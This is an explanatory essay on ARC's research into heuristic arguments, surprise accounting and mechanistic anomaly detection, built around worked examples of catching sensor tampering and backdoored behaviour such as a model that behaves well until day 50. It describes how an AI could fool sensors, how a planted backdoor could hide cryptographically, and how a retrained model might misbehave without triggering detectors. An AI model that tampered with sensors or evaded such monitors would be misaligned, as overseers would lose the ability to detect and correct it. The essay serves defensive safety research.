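The estimator G included a covariance in its estimate of an average. A single input has no covariance, so the builder needs another rule to apply the argument to it.

We can get one by writing each quantity as its mean plus a deviation. For any *a* and *b*, with deviations *a*′ = *a* − E[*a*] and *b*′ = *b* − E[*b*],

*ab* = E[*a*]E[*b*] + E[*a*]*b*′ + E[*b*]*a*′ + *a*′*b*′.

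On average, the two middle terms vanish and the last one equals the covariance, which the presumption of independence sets to zero. So a natural rule for single inputs is to keep *a*′*b*′ if the argument mentions that covariance, and drop it otherwise. The results then depend on how somebody states the argument:

| Argument | Estimate of E[*f*] | Normal input | Anomalous input |
|---|---|---|---|
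| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *u* and *v* have covariance 0.9 | 0.9 | 4 | 4 |
| *u* and *v* share *z*, which has variance 0.9 | 0.9 | 4 | 0 |

Both nonempty arguments are true and give the right average. But the argument from covariance applies to any agreement between *u* and *v*, whatever its cause, so a detector that uses it misses the anomalous input. The detection rule requires only that arguments give a low estimate of the average loss, so it gives no reason to prefer the argument that mentions *z*. The builder would need a further criterion, such as a score for the explanation as a whole.

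An estimator could instead use the average covariance on every input, which would give 0.9 on both. In a deep network, products also feed into later products, so the deviations in one layer depend on which terms the argument kept in earlier layers. The extension to single inputs remains tentative even for circuits made only of additions and multiplications.

As with a distance detector, none of this works unless the model computes *z* somewhere.

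### What a good estimator would satisfy

Nobody has yet written down a satisfactory G. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues proposed six properties that it should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so that G(*aX* + *bY* | π) = *a*G(*X* | π) + *b*G(*Y* | π).
- Anyone who can prove that *X* ≥ 0 can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate of *X* at or above zero, whatever other arguments G receives.
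- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument relates *X* to *Y*, the estimate of *XY* is the product of their estimates.

The properties about irrelevant arguments and unrelated quantities are informal, because "irrelevant" and "relates" have no exact definition here. The 2022 paper reports that no known estimator has all six properties.

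An estimator that returns the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds can give inconsistent estimates. Suppose *A* and *B* are each 0 or 1 and we can prove nothing else about them. The estimator then returns ½ for each of *AB*, *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*). These estimates add up to 2, but the products add up to 1 because exactly one of them equals 1 and the rest equal 0.

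Maximum entropy is a more serious candidate. It picks the most uncertain probability distribution that fits the known facts. Xu told Filan that ARC had tried several versions and found them all unsatisfying. With maximum entropy over all the wires, adding an AND gate to a circuit raises the probabilities of the gate's inputs and makes them look correlated, even if the gate's output is connected to nothing and the gate can't affect its inputs.

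Xu also thinks that it is probably infeasible to maintain a distribution over only the states the circuit can actually be in, and that a detector shouldn't be restricted to such states anyway. On the anomalous input, the detector should be able to take both sensor readings as 2 while estimating their product as 0.

The six properties do not include steady improvement, because valid arguments can make an estimate worse. The first proof about the square roots moved G from 90 to 90.5, further from the true sum of 78. G could not have known this in advance, and Christiano and colleagues tried in 2024 to turn that observation into a seventh property. If G could predict that an argument would raise its estimate, it should already have raised it. So for any smaller set of arguments π′ contained in π,

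G(G(*Y* | π) | π′) = G(*Y* | π′).

They call this iterated estimation. Before G sees the digit of √101, for instance, it should estimate that its next estimate will be 90. A related property, error orthogonality, requires that G's estimates of other quantities also don't help predict its error.

Both properties may be too easy to satisfy. G could recognise questions about its own output and return the required answer as a special case, without becoming better at estimating. The properties also do little to constrain what G returns for a simple expression, since every equation they yield contains G's own code.

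### Two attempts to combine arguments

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried judging G over a distribution of problems. They call an estimate *f*(*Y*) accurate with respect to a predictor *X* if E[(*Y* − *f*(*Y*))*X*] = 0. Suppose *Y* = 2*c*₁ + 3*c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are independent with mean zero and variance 1. The estimate 3*c*₂ is right on average, but its error is 2*c*₁, so it is not accurate with respect to *c*₁. An accurate estimate must make full use of each predictor, at least linearly. If two arguments each supply a predictor, G should combine them so that its error is uncorrelated with both.

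This turned out to be hard in simple cases. The first test was to estimate the average product of *n* Gaussian variables with known covariances, which equals a sum with one term for each way of pairing up the variables. Two arguments might each compute a different part of the sum. Christiano and colleagues proved that combining them accurately by a weighted sum is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They found an approximate method, but its running time can grow exponentially with *n*.

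The second test was the permanent of a matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. Three quick estimates use the row sums, the column sums and the total of all entries, respectively. Combining them by linear regression gives an accurate estimate over random matrices. But the combined estimate is negative for a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, although a matrix without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the estimate from the total avoids this problem and has a natural justification, but the result is not accurate in the required sense.

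Accuracy also depends on the distribution of problems, and any choice of distribution seems arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues rejected accuracy as a substitute for iterated estimation and had no other substitute they found satisfactory. They still endorse linearity and respect for proofs, but a known estimator for logic circuits has both properties and still changes its estimates when given uninformative arguments. The detection rule therefore refers to an algorithm that nobody has defined.

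### Arguments chosen to mislead

A well-behaved estimator can still give a bad estimate if somebody selects which arguments it receives. Nine of the twenty digits in the square-root example are 5 or more, and they add up to 60. If G receives proofs of those nine digits and nothing about the other eleven, it returns 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5, far above the true sum of 78, although every proof is valid.

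This matters for detection because the builder searches for arguments that make the estimated loss low. Such a search favours facts that lower the estimate over facts that raise it, so it could produce a low estimate without explaining the model's performance.

Xu discussed two remedies with Filan. One is to run two searches, one for arguments that raise the estimate and one for arguments that lower it, but this fails when there is more to find on one side. Xu prefers to give G everything the search examined, including what it discarded. A search that had examined all twenty digits could then no longer leave out eleven of them. If the presumption of independence is right on average, each new fact is as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it, so no search method can systematically bias G's estimate. Christiano and colleagues also suggest penalizing an argument for each computation it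 presents, which would not prevent misleading arguments from distorting G's estimate but would steer the search towards short explanations.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, developed causal scrubbing, a different test of explanations. A researcher states a hypothesis about which parts of a model matter and what information they carry. The researcher then reruns the model, replacing every activation that should not matter under the hypothesis with its value on another input. If the model performs as well as before, the hypothesis accounts for its performance. As in a heuristic argument, anything the hypothesis leaves out counts as unrelated by default.

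In the two-route example, the hypothesis is that only *z* matters. We keep *z* and replace *e*₁ and *e*₂ with values from random trusted examples. The output then averages 4 on the normal input and 0 on the anomalous one, matching the argument about *z*. Individual runs vary, with a standard deviation of 0.9 on the normal input, so we would average over several. The procedure works on a single input without any extra rule, a considerable advantage over an estimator built for averages.

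ARC's reservation about such methods is that they find part of the answer by measurement. Xu told Filan that ARC wants its explanations to be fully mechanistic, with no empirical parts, but would happily call an approach of this kind a heuristic argument if it succeeded. Measurement is impractical for rare behaviour, since it takes about a billion runs to see a failure that happens once in a billion. It also takes more computation if the researcher replaces activations separately along each path through the network, because the number of paths rises exponentially with depth. But ruling out measurement seems stricter than necessary for a detector that only has to judge the current input.

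### Outliers among the features that matter

ARC's approach is still a form of outlier detection, but Neyman says the hope is to find the features of the activations that causally explain good performance on *D*, then look for outliers among those. The unused activation *w*, which caused the Mahalanobis detector's false alarm, would never appear in an explanation of *f*, so an extreme value of *w* would not trigger this detector. If good performance depended on the product of three activations always being +1, the explanation would have to include that product, and the detector could catch a change in it even if the Mahalanobis distance stayed the same.

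These features come from an argument, but nobody yet has a language for writing such arguments about a large network. By 2024, Christiano and colleagues had become interested in a more concrete version called activation modelling, in which the explanation is a probability distribution over the network's activations. Training adjusts the distribution until it is consistent from one layer to the next and accounts for the behaviour. They mention fitting a Gaussian to each layer as the simplest case, but say it is far too crude to explain arbitrary behaviour.

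Flagging improbable activations with this simplest version amounts to using the Mahalanobis detector. Activation modelling improves on that detector only if it represents more complicated structure and prioritizes whatever explains the output. How much of such a model one can compute from the weights is a separate problem. For the small transformer that finds the largest of four numbers, ARC reports a heuristic estimate much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds.

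### Whether there is anything to formalise

A sceptic can reasonably doubt that heuristic arguments form a single subject. The argument about primes combines ordinary logic with ordinary statistics. Simple distributions are often a good guess in number theory and in data, but this doesn't show that one formal system underlies both. Any claim that two parts of a circuit are independent is a mathematical statement that somebody could prove or refute in the usual way.

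One of ARC's own examples gives the sceptic some support. The presumption of independence predicts that *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, with about three among values up to a million. But there are none, because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one. Xu admitted to Filan that the heuristic argument for this case is basically the proof.

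Christiano and colleagues motivate heuristic arguments partly with what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, which holds that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, a circuit with 20 input bits and 5 output bits might never output 00000. A random function would have this property with a probability of about one in 10¹⁴⁴⁵⁸, so the circuit's behavior calls for an explanation.

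The explanation might be purely logical, for example that the last step always sets one output bit to 1, or it might be partly statistical. If one output bit is a random function of only three inputs, it is always 1 with probability 1/256, which makes the property far less surprising. A general account of why circuits have surprising properties would need to handle both kinds of reason and mixtures of them. Ordinary statistics doesn't provide such an account, so circuits make a better case for ARC's project than the primes do.

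The principle is very unlikely to hold without limits. In any given proof system, some true statements have no proof, and some of the reasons for a circuit's behaviour may depend on such statements. Cryptography creates a more practical problem, since a circuit can have a surprising property for a reason that nobody can find without a secret key. An attacker who planted a backdoor could in principle use this to hide how it works. A detector for ordinary trained models needs only a much weaker condition, that the good behaviour of the particular network has a reason that a search can find and that G can apply to a single input.

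## Surprise accounting

In the two-route example, two true arguments gave the right average output, but only the one that mentioned *z* led to a detector that caught the forgery. Surprise accounting is a way to choose between such arguments by scoring each one in bits. Hilton, a researcher at ARC, set it out in June 2024, but the idea goes back to the 2022 paper on the presumption of independence.

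### Counting coincidences

Suppose a circuit with *n* input bits outputs 1 on every input. Anyone can prove this by running all 2ⁿ inputs. Christiano and colleagues accept that such a proof explains the behaviour, but they consider it a bad explanation. At first the mystery was why the circuit always outputs 1, and now it is why every one of the 2ⁿ steps happened to work out. They suggested measuring how surprised we are in total once we have an explanation, counting the explanation itself as well as the behaviour:

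total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. Surprise accounting adds two terms, both measured in bits. The first counts the things that must be true of this particular network for the explanation to apply to it. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who accepts the explanation and treats everything else as random. ARC compares these terms to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, which Gross and colleagues had to trade off in different units.

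### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs. The inputs feed two trees, each with seven AND and OR gates that reduce eight values to one, and a final gate combines the two results. Any wire into a gate may have a NOT, which flips its value. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations, even though it looks random.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits left in the behaviour | Total |
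|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so 256 TRUEs in a row carry 256 bits of surprise. An exhaustive proof would not reduce the total, because it only moves those 256 bits from the outputs to the explanation.

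Pointing out that the last gate is an OR instead of an AND takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, which leaves about 0.415 bits of surprise (log₂(1/0.75)) for each of the 256 outputs. This is a large improvement, but it is far from a proof.

The next step pairs each wire in the top half with its counterpart in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT, while in each of the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. Specifying this takes 15 bits, one per pair. The wires in each of the first eight pairs always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. If the two gates they feed are of different types, the outputs are also exactly opposite, and if the gates are of the same type, the correlation disappears. Because the types are still unknown, the correlation halves at each of the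 three layers and is −1/8 at the last gate. Two values that tend to disagree are less likely to both be FALSE, so the chance of TRUE rises from 0.75 to about 0.78. This reduces the surprise of the outputs by 15.08 bits but adds 15 bits to the explanation, so the total falls by only 0.08 bits.

Finally, each AND gate in one half corresponds to an OR gate in the other. Stating this takes 7 bits, and with it included, no correlation is lost between gates. The bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and the last gate must output TRUE. These 7 bits remove all of the remaining 91.17 bits of surprise.

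Neither pattern helps much alone. Without the pattern of NOTs, the pattern of gates would produce no correlation on average, and the total would rise to 114.25 bits. This makes explanations harder to find automatically. A correlation reaches the last gate only through an unbroken chain of four pairs of NOTs, so including a single pair adds one bit to the total and removes none. Even a whole chain adds 4 bits and removes only 1.9. A search that added one fact at a time, and kept only those that lowered the total, would stop at the OR gate.

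### When an explanation is good enough

ARC made the circuit by choosing the gates and NOTs of the top half at random, copying the negation of that half, and joining the two with an OR. Among all circuits with this layout, one in 2²³ (about 8.4 million) has the complete pattern, so the construction amounts to 23 bits of selection. The best explanation also has a total surprise of 23 bits. An explanation with less surprise would need structure that ARC didn't put in, which could be there only by chance.

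This suggests a stopping rule: once the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that produced the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks released in January 2026, defines "full understanding" this way. For a trained network, the optimisation is the selection of weights by training, and it can't exceed the number of bits that the weights take up.

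The best explanation does not have to be a proof. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, the best explanation would probably treat the output as random.

The same rule determines when a lookup table counts as an explanation. Suppose a network has learned to answer 100 questions with one digit each. A table of the answers takes 100 × log₂10, or about 332 bits, and leaves no surprise. If the network has memorised random digits, no shorter explanation exists and the table is good enough. If the questions are sums and the network actually adds, an explanation of how it adds may take far fewer bits. The table would then be a poor explanation, even though every entry is correct. It would also be useless to a detector, because it has no entry for a new question.

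### Description length and the Bayesian information criterion

Statisticians have long scored models in a similar way. The minimum description length principle favours the model that takes the fewest bits to state, together with the bits needed to encode the data once the model is given. The Bayesian information criterion approximates this. In bits, and up to a constant factor, it is

(*k*/2) log₂*n* + log₂(1/*L*),

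where *k* is the number of fitted parameters, *n* the number of observations and *L* the probability of the data under the fitted model. ARC describes total surprise as very similar to this criterion.

These methods choose a model for a dataset, whereas surprise accounting rates explanations of a model we already have. Given the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs as data, minimum description length would select a trivial circuit that ignores its input and outputs TRUE. The trivial circuit summarizes the data very well, but it doesn't explain why this particular circuit of 15 gates also always outputs TRUE. In surprise accounting, the short sentence "it always outputs TRUE" should count as the full 256 bits of surprise, because it assumes the coincidence we wanted to explain.

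So the first term depends on what we take to be the default, not just on the length of a sentence. The circuit example treats every gate as equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If the default allowed all 16 possible gates with two inputs, pointing out the OR would take 4 bits instead of 1. An estimator can also contain information that the first term doesn't count. If it has a built-in option to run the circuit on every input, a single bit that switches the option on would seem to explain everything. There is no agreed way to choose the default. The fall from 256 bits to 23 would hold under most sensible defaults, but the advantage of 0.08 bits from the pattern of NOTs would not.

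Continuous quantities add a further choice, since the surprise in finding two numbers equal depends on how precisely we compare them.

### From a score to a detector

In 2024, ARC sketched how this could become an algorithm. The builder starts with a generic explanation with free parameters. In the circuit, these would record whether each pair of wires or gates is the same or different. In a realistic network, they might belong to a model of the activations, such as a variational autoencoder. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to minimise total surprise. ARC expects that the explanation has to be trained alongside the network, so that it can account for how training selected the network, including any backdoor. The builder uses the finished explanation to check properties of the network or to detect anomalies.

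The sketch does not include a rule for that last step. Total surprise is a score for an explanation over a whole distribution, but a detector needs a score for a single input. In the circuit, the OR explanation leaves 0.415 bits of surprise on every input and the complete explanation leaves none, so neither singles out an input as unusual.

In the two-route example, surprise accounting can distinguish the two arguments if the explanation must cover more than the average output. Suppose the variables are Gaussian and the builder has 1,000 trusted inputs. If only the average output needs explaining, the arguments from covariance and from *z* do equally well on the second term. Now suppose the explanation must also account for the activations *u*, *v* and *z*. If the three are treated as independent, their dependence adds 3.32 bits of surprise per input. Pointing out the covariance of *u* and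 *v* removes 1.20 of these bits, while pointing out that *u* and *v* are each *z* plus a small independent disturbance removes all 3.32. Over 1,000 inputs, the argument from *z* removes about 2,100 bits more than the argument from covariance, and the Bayesian information criterion's penalty is only about 5 bits for each extra parameter. Surprise accounting would therefore favour the argument from *z*, which is the one that catches the forgery.

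The builder could then score a new input by how surprising its activations are under that explanation. The normal input carries 3.2 bits more surprise than the least surprising input possible, and the anomalous one carries 57.7 bits more. But these numbers are just the squared Mahalanobis distances from earlier, multiplied by 0.72. The false alarm also returns if the explanation has to cover the unused activation *w*, because a value of *w* = 10 adds 72 bits to a harmless input.

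The builder has no reason to prefer *z* if the explanation only has to cover the output, but requiring it to cover every activation reintroduces *w*, so a workable score has to fall somewhere in between. ARC calls the general problem capacity allocation. In October 2024, ARC wrote that a good loss function for explanations should require quality only where it is relevant to the behaviour, and listed this among its open subproblems.

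### Rare mechanisms save few bits

Frequent behaviour dominates the total surprise, which is a problem when the dangerous behaviour is rare. For Filan's AI that behaves well until day 50, Xu held that any explanation has to include the fact that the date check always came out the same way. Under surprise accounting, this is true only if including the fact reduces surprise by more bits than it takes to state. Suppose the default estimate gives the other branch a one-in-a-million chance of running on each input. The surprise from never seeing it run on a million trusted inputs is then only 1.4 bits. If stating that the check's result never changes takes more than 1.4 bits, the best-scoring explanation leaves the fact out. It would then give the same estimate on day 50 as on day 49, and the detector would raise no alarm.

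Leaving the condition that kept the bad mechanism switched off out of the explanation harms the detector. Leaving out the mechanism itself does no harm, because the detector is supposed to flag whatever the explanation doesn't cover. Rare but harmless mechanisms also save few bits, and each one left out of the explanation could cause a false alarm.

A remedy modelled on fine-tuning would fit the explanation in two stages. The first stage explains the model's overall loss, which should favor a rich account of how the model works. The second refits that explanation with extra weight on a rare event, and counts only the bits added in refitting. This is promising for estimating how often a known kind of disaster will occur. It suits anomaly detection less well because the builder must specify the rare event in advance, and anomaly detection was attractive because it didn't require this.

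An explanation can sometimes cover rare cases without being refitted. If we had established only that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, the 23-bit explanation would still have the lowest total of the four, and it also covers the remaining 1%. This works because the same structure produces every output. However, a mechanism that was inactive throughout training may share little with the behaviour the explanation was fitted to.

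### Trials on trained networks

ARC has done surprise accounting only by hand and only on extremely small trained networks. The networks it studied longest read a sequence of numbers one at a time and must give the position of the second largest. The smallest has ten weights, reads two numbers, and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries.

For two numbers *x*₀ and *x*₁, this network's answer depends on whether *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁ is positive or negative. The coefficients *a*₀ and *a*₁ are always positive, but their values depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four regions, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger. In the other two, the network is accurate only because they are almost equal. ARC's account of the surprise runs as follows:

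| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of four weights is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients in the other two regions agree to one part in 2¹¹ | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

These checks predict the error rate almost exactly, so very little surprise remains in the behaviour. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding, but it judged the match without measuring the optimisation, whereas the amount of selection in the circuit was known exactly.

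The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries to shorten the analysis and thinks it more or less fully understands the network, though this is less clear. Its attempt to understand a network with 432 weights and ten input numbers failed. ARC worked out roughly what five of the sixteen hidden neurons compute (one of them tracks the largest number up to the step before last), but most of the others have too many strong connections to isolate. It could not use this partial understanding to adequately estimate the network's 95.3% accuracy. Analyzing the regions one by one would not solve the problem, because their number grows exponentially with depth and the analysis would soon require more bits than the weights contain.

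People found all of these explanations, so the results don't test ARC's proposal to fit explanations by gradient descent. ARC also didn't use the explanations to flag individual inputs. A commenter on Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) had already objected that surprise accounting shows how to measure an explanation once we have interpreted the system, but not how to interpret it. The circuit example is open to this objection, since its author knew the pattern before he started counting. Hilton conceded that his reply did not fully answer the objection, but still called it "quite a promising option" to require explanations to meet some information-theoretic standard of this sort.

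ARC has since moved on to other measures. Its October 2024 overview called surprise accounting an informal framework with many missing details. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a different goal: estimating a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Instead of adding up the bits in an explanation, this version only requires its length to be roughly proportional to the number of weights. An explanation could meet that goal by simply stating the average, so ARC also requires it to support good estimates for randomly chosen questions about the network. By 2026, ARC still used surprise accounting to define full understanding but was less focused on achieving it, and said that merely matching sampling on the network with 432 weights would be a major breakthrough.

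Explanation and compression are still linked after this change. In a later account of the research, a member of ARC writes that the best way to communicate a network's structure is probably some form of compression, but that counting bits alone is not enough. For example, AlphaZero learned board games without any training data, so a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines all of its weights. Someone with only that program would have to repeat the training to learn anything about how AlphaZero plays. The writer suggests adding a series of longer programs that take less time to run. The writer also says that ARC has mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection for now, because nobody has yet turned the hope behind it into a precise mathematical conjecture.

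## Choosing which reasons count as normal

A complete explanation of why the diamond appears safe on trusted data could include tampering, because tampering has some small probability even in situations like the trusted ones. A detector that only checked whether the explanation covers a new input would then accept a forgery. The detector's builder needs a rule that separates the normal reasons from the rest without knowing in advance which ones are bad.

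### Leaving out what the trusted data can spare

Under the rule that ARC proposed in 2022, the builder picks a constant ε that is larger than the share of trusted behaviour that bad reasons could be responsible for. A sub-explanation keeps only some of the mechanisms in the explanation. ARC calls it plausibly good if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on trusted data. The sub-explanation that contains all the good reasons and no bad ones passes this test, but others pass too, and nobody knows which is the right one. The rule therefore uses the worst case and scores a new input by the smallest share of the model's output that any plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for. The detector raises an alarm if that share is low.

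In the simplest case, the diamond can appear safe for several separate reasons, and only one of them operates on each input. Suppose there are four, and the last is tampering:

| Reason | Share of trusted data | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harmless reason | 0.6 | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Second harmless reason | 0.3 | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Third harmless reason | 0.099 | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
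| Tampering | 0.001 | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

With ε = 0.01, a sub-explanation has to account for 0.99 of the trusted data. It can leave out tampering, which lowers that share by only 0.001, but it can't leave out the third reason, because it would then account for only 0.901. With ε = 0.1, 0.901 is enough, so the detector also raises an alarm about the harmless third reason. With ε = 0.0005, a sub-explanation can't leave anything out, so the detector misses the tampering.

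When the reasons are separate like this, the rule flags every input whose reason has a share of ε or less. So it works only if tampering is rarer than every harmless reason and ε lies between their shares. But some harmless reasons may be at least as rare as tampering. ARC imagines a billion equally common kinds of object permanence, with ε set to one in a billion. A sub-explanation can leave out any one of them, so the rule would flag every input.

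ARC considers these false alarms manageable. A smaller ε would prevent them, but the builder would then have to vouch for a cleaner trusted set. The builder could instead ask the AI for a distribution of plans in which the reasons for success appear in roughly their usual proportions. Leaving one kind of object permanence out of the explanation would then leave only a billionth of the plans unexplained, while leaving out tampering would leave a whole batch of tampering plans unexplained.

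### Terms of a sum

Real explanations rarely divide into separate cases, but the rule also works on the two-route example, where several terms contribute to each output. With Gaussian variables, the four terms of *f* = *z*² + *ze*₁ + *ze*₂ + *e*₁*e*₂ account for 89.5%, 5.0%, 5.0% and 0.6% of the variance on trusted data. If ε is 0.01, a sub-explanation can leave out only *e*₁*e*₂. The other three terms add up to 4 on the normal input, which is the whole output, and to 0 on the anomalous one. The detector therefore flags the anomalous input without anyone having to specify which term is bad.

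This depends on limiting what a sub-explanation can be. Here there are only 16, one for each subset of the four terms. If the builder allowed any classifier that sorts inputs into explained and unexplained, then for every new input, some classifier would accept all the trusted inputs and reject only that one. That classifier would count as plausibly good, so every input would get a score of zero. ARC therefore wants choosing a sub-explanation to resemble picking terms from a sum, without allowing anyone to cherry-pick individual inputs.

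Between those extremes, the result depends on how finely the explanation divides the mechanisms. If it treated *z*² as a separate mechanism whenever *z* lies between 1.99 and 2.01, a sub-explanation could leave that mechanism out at ε = 0.01, because the band supplies only about 0.5% of the trusted variance. The detector would then flag the normal input. For the rule to work, the explanation must already group harmless variation together, because adjusting ε can't do this.

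### When the right answer is new

ARC itself raised a more serious objection. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted data, then a clever defence against the first robber is also an unusual reason for the diamond to appear safe. A sub-explanation can leave out the defence and still explain the trusted data equally well, so the detector flags the defence just as it would flag tampering.

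Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts written after leaving ARC, describes a robber who attacks with a swarm of nanobots and an AI that shoots them down with its own swarm. It is hard to believe that any natural boundary would count this defense as normal but tampering as abnormal. Matolcsi expects false alarms even when a robber brings a slightly different drill, while others at ARC expect them only in stranger situations. Without a working algorithm, neither side can show that it is right. In a reply to the posts, another ARC researcher listed false alarms among the objections that seemed most important.

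One response is to accept the alarms. Xu described a routine to Filan in which the detector flags every mechanism that is not on a list of known good ones. People then take their time inspecting the case. If it is harmless, they add the mechanism to the list, and if it is bad, they retrain the model. This could be enough to catch a model that suddenly starts acting against its users, if the world changes slowly and people can wait. ARC concedes that in some high-stakes situations even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or people might be unable to judge the flagged case. Retraining could also produce a model that still misbehaves but no longer sets off the alarm.

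The routine doesn't help if we want the AI to do something new, such as deflecting a meteor or curing a cancer that nobody has cured. For these cases, Xu wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason but allows it to be in the vault for any reason. Similarly, a patient should look healthy because they are healthy, however the drug worked. ARC sees no way to draw this distinction with a single sensor, because nothing in the chain of causes from the robber's plans to the image on the screen marks the point we care about.

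### Two sensors and their common cause

A second sensor could mark that point. Xu's version has a camera and a scale, with a diamond present half the time in training. Each sensor is on half the time, and because the diamond turns both on, they are on together half the time rather than the quarter expected if they were independent. Each can also misfire, but they misfire together so rarely that an explanation can leave out that coincidence and still account for 99.9% of the variance.

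ARC's proposal keeps the ε rule for the event that both sensors are on, but also requires a sub-explanation to account for each sensor separately on the new input. Among the sub-explanations that do, the builder looks for the one that accounts for the least of the agreement between the sensors.

Xu illustrates this with an example in which a robber is coming and there are five levers to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth turns on the first sensor, and the fifth turns on the second. Each pull costs a dollar, so a search for the cheapest plan that turns on both sensors will find the one that tampers with them by pulling the fourth and fifth levers.

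| | Build the wall | Tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Levers | 1, 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 |
| Cost | $3 | $2 |
| What explains each sensor | The wall keeps the diamond safe, and the diamond turns on the sensor | A separate lever turns on each sensor |
| What explains both together | A safe diamond turns on both | Two misfires coincide |
| Can a sub-explanation leave that out? | No, the trusted data need it | Yes, it hardly ever happened in training |
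| Result | No alarm | Alarm |

The wall is new, but every sub-explanation must include it to meet the condition, because without the wall neither sensor would be on. From the safe diamond onwards, the explanation is the same as in training. ARC describes this as finding the earliest point where the causal histories of the two sensors meet.

In the two-route example, suppose a new kind of defence adds *n* to *z*, and *n* was zero throughout training. If *n* = 2 and everything else is zero, both readings are 2 and the output is 4. Under the plain ε rule, a sub-explanation can leave out *n* and account for none of the output, which causes a false alarm. Under the extra condition, the sub-explanation must keep *n* to account for the readings. It must also keep the step from *z* to *z*², which supplies most of the trusted variance, so it accounts for the full 4. On the forged input, it must keep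 *e*₁ and *e*₂ but can still leave out their product.

This result relies on the explanation treating *z* as one quantity, whatever changed it. If the explanation listed *n*² as a separate term, a sub-explanation could keep the effect of *n* on each reading, leave out *n*², and flag the defence again. So the sensors locate the diamond only if the explanation already has a point where the old and new causes combine. ARC said the approach depended on such details and put it aside until they were settled. The approach looked plausible for cumulant propagation, a simple kind of explanation that passes averages, variances and similar statistics from layer to layer. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) still expects explanations to help define training goals by the causes of what we observe, but reports little recent work on this because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck.

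Filan raised a problem that more sensors won't fix. If a capable AI wants both sensors to be on, its intention is a common cause of both, and so seems to explain why they are on. Xu replied that an explanation has to be more detailed. Wanting an outcome doesn't guarantee it, so the explanation must include the particular steps by which the AI manipulated each sensor. But Xu also called this part of the theory confusing.

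Filan also asked about harmless improvements to the sensors, such as better electronics or healthier people watching the screens, which could change how the sensors agree. Xu suggested leaving such upgrades to people, or making them gradually. For instance, people could install a sixth camera and then use the first five to check a new trusted set. Xu thought it most likely that nothing in the whole programme would work. But if ARC could detect anomalies in familiar situations, Xu expected that it could probably detect them in new situations too.

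### Half-finished tampering

ARC later considered another way to tell tampering from a new defence. Tampering that stops halfway tends to leave the sensor readings inconsistent, while a real defence that stops halfway may fail, but the readings will consistently show the failure. So the builder could delete some of the actions in a plan and use the predictor to see what the cameras would then show.

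The five-lever example shows how this would work. If lever 5 is left out of the tampering plan, the first sensor turns on but the second stays off, and this disagreement reveals the tampering. If any one of the other plan's three levers is left out, no wall is built, so the robber takes the diamond and both sensors turn off. The outcome is bad, but the sensors agree. Unlike the ε rule, this test needs no record of which reasons were common in training.

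Roger and colleagues' probe for signs of tampering, described earlier, uses a similar idea. However, it learns from inconsistent measurements already in the data, while ARC's proposal would produce the inconsistency by deleting actions.

Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but has four objections. The first is that nobody knows how to carry it out in a principled way or why heuristic explanations would be the right tool. If the AI wrote its plans in English, we could delete half the sentences. Even if it wrote them in a machine language that nobody can read, crudely deleting parts or adding noise to the AI's activations might reveal something. Matolcsi supports such experiments but doesn't see how they relate to the rest of ARC's research.

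The second objection is that there are too many combinations of actions to test, though Matolcsi doesn't give it much weight. A plan with 100 actions has about 10³⁰ subsets, but deleting one action at a time takes only 100 runs. Those runs would expose any plan in which some action is needed to fool one camera but not the others. A plan with a backup for every such action would require a better search.

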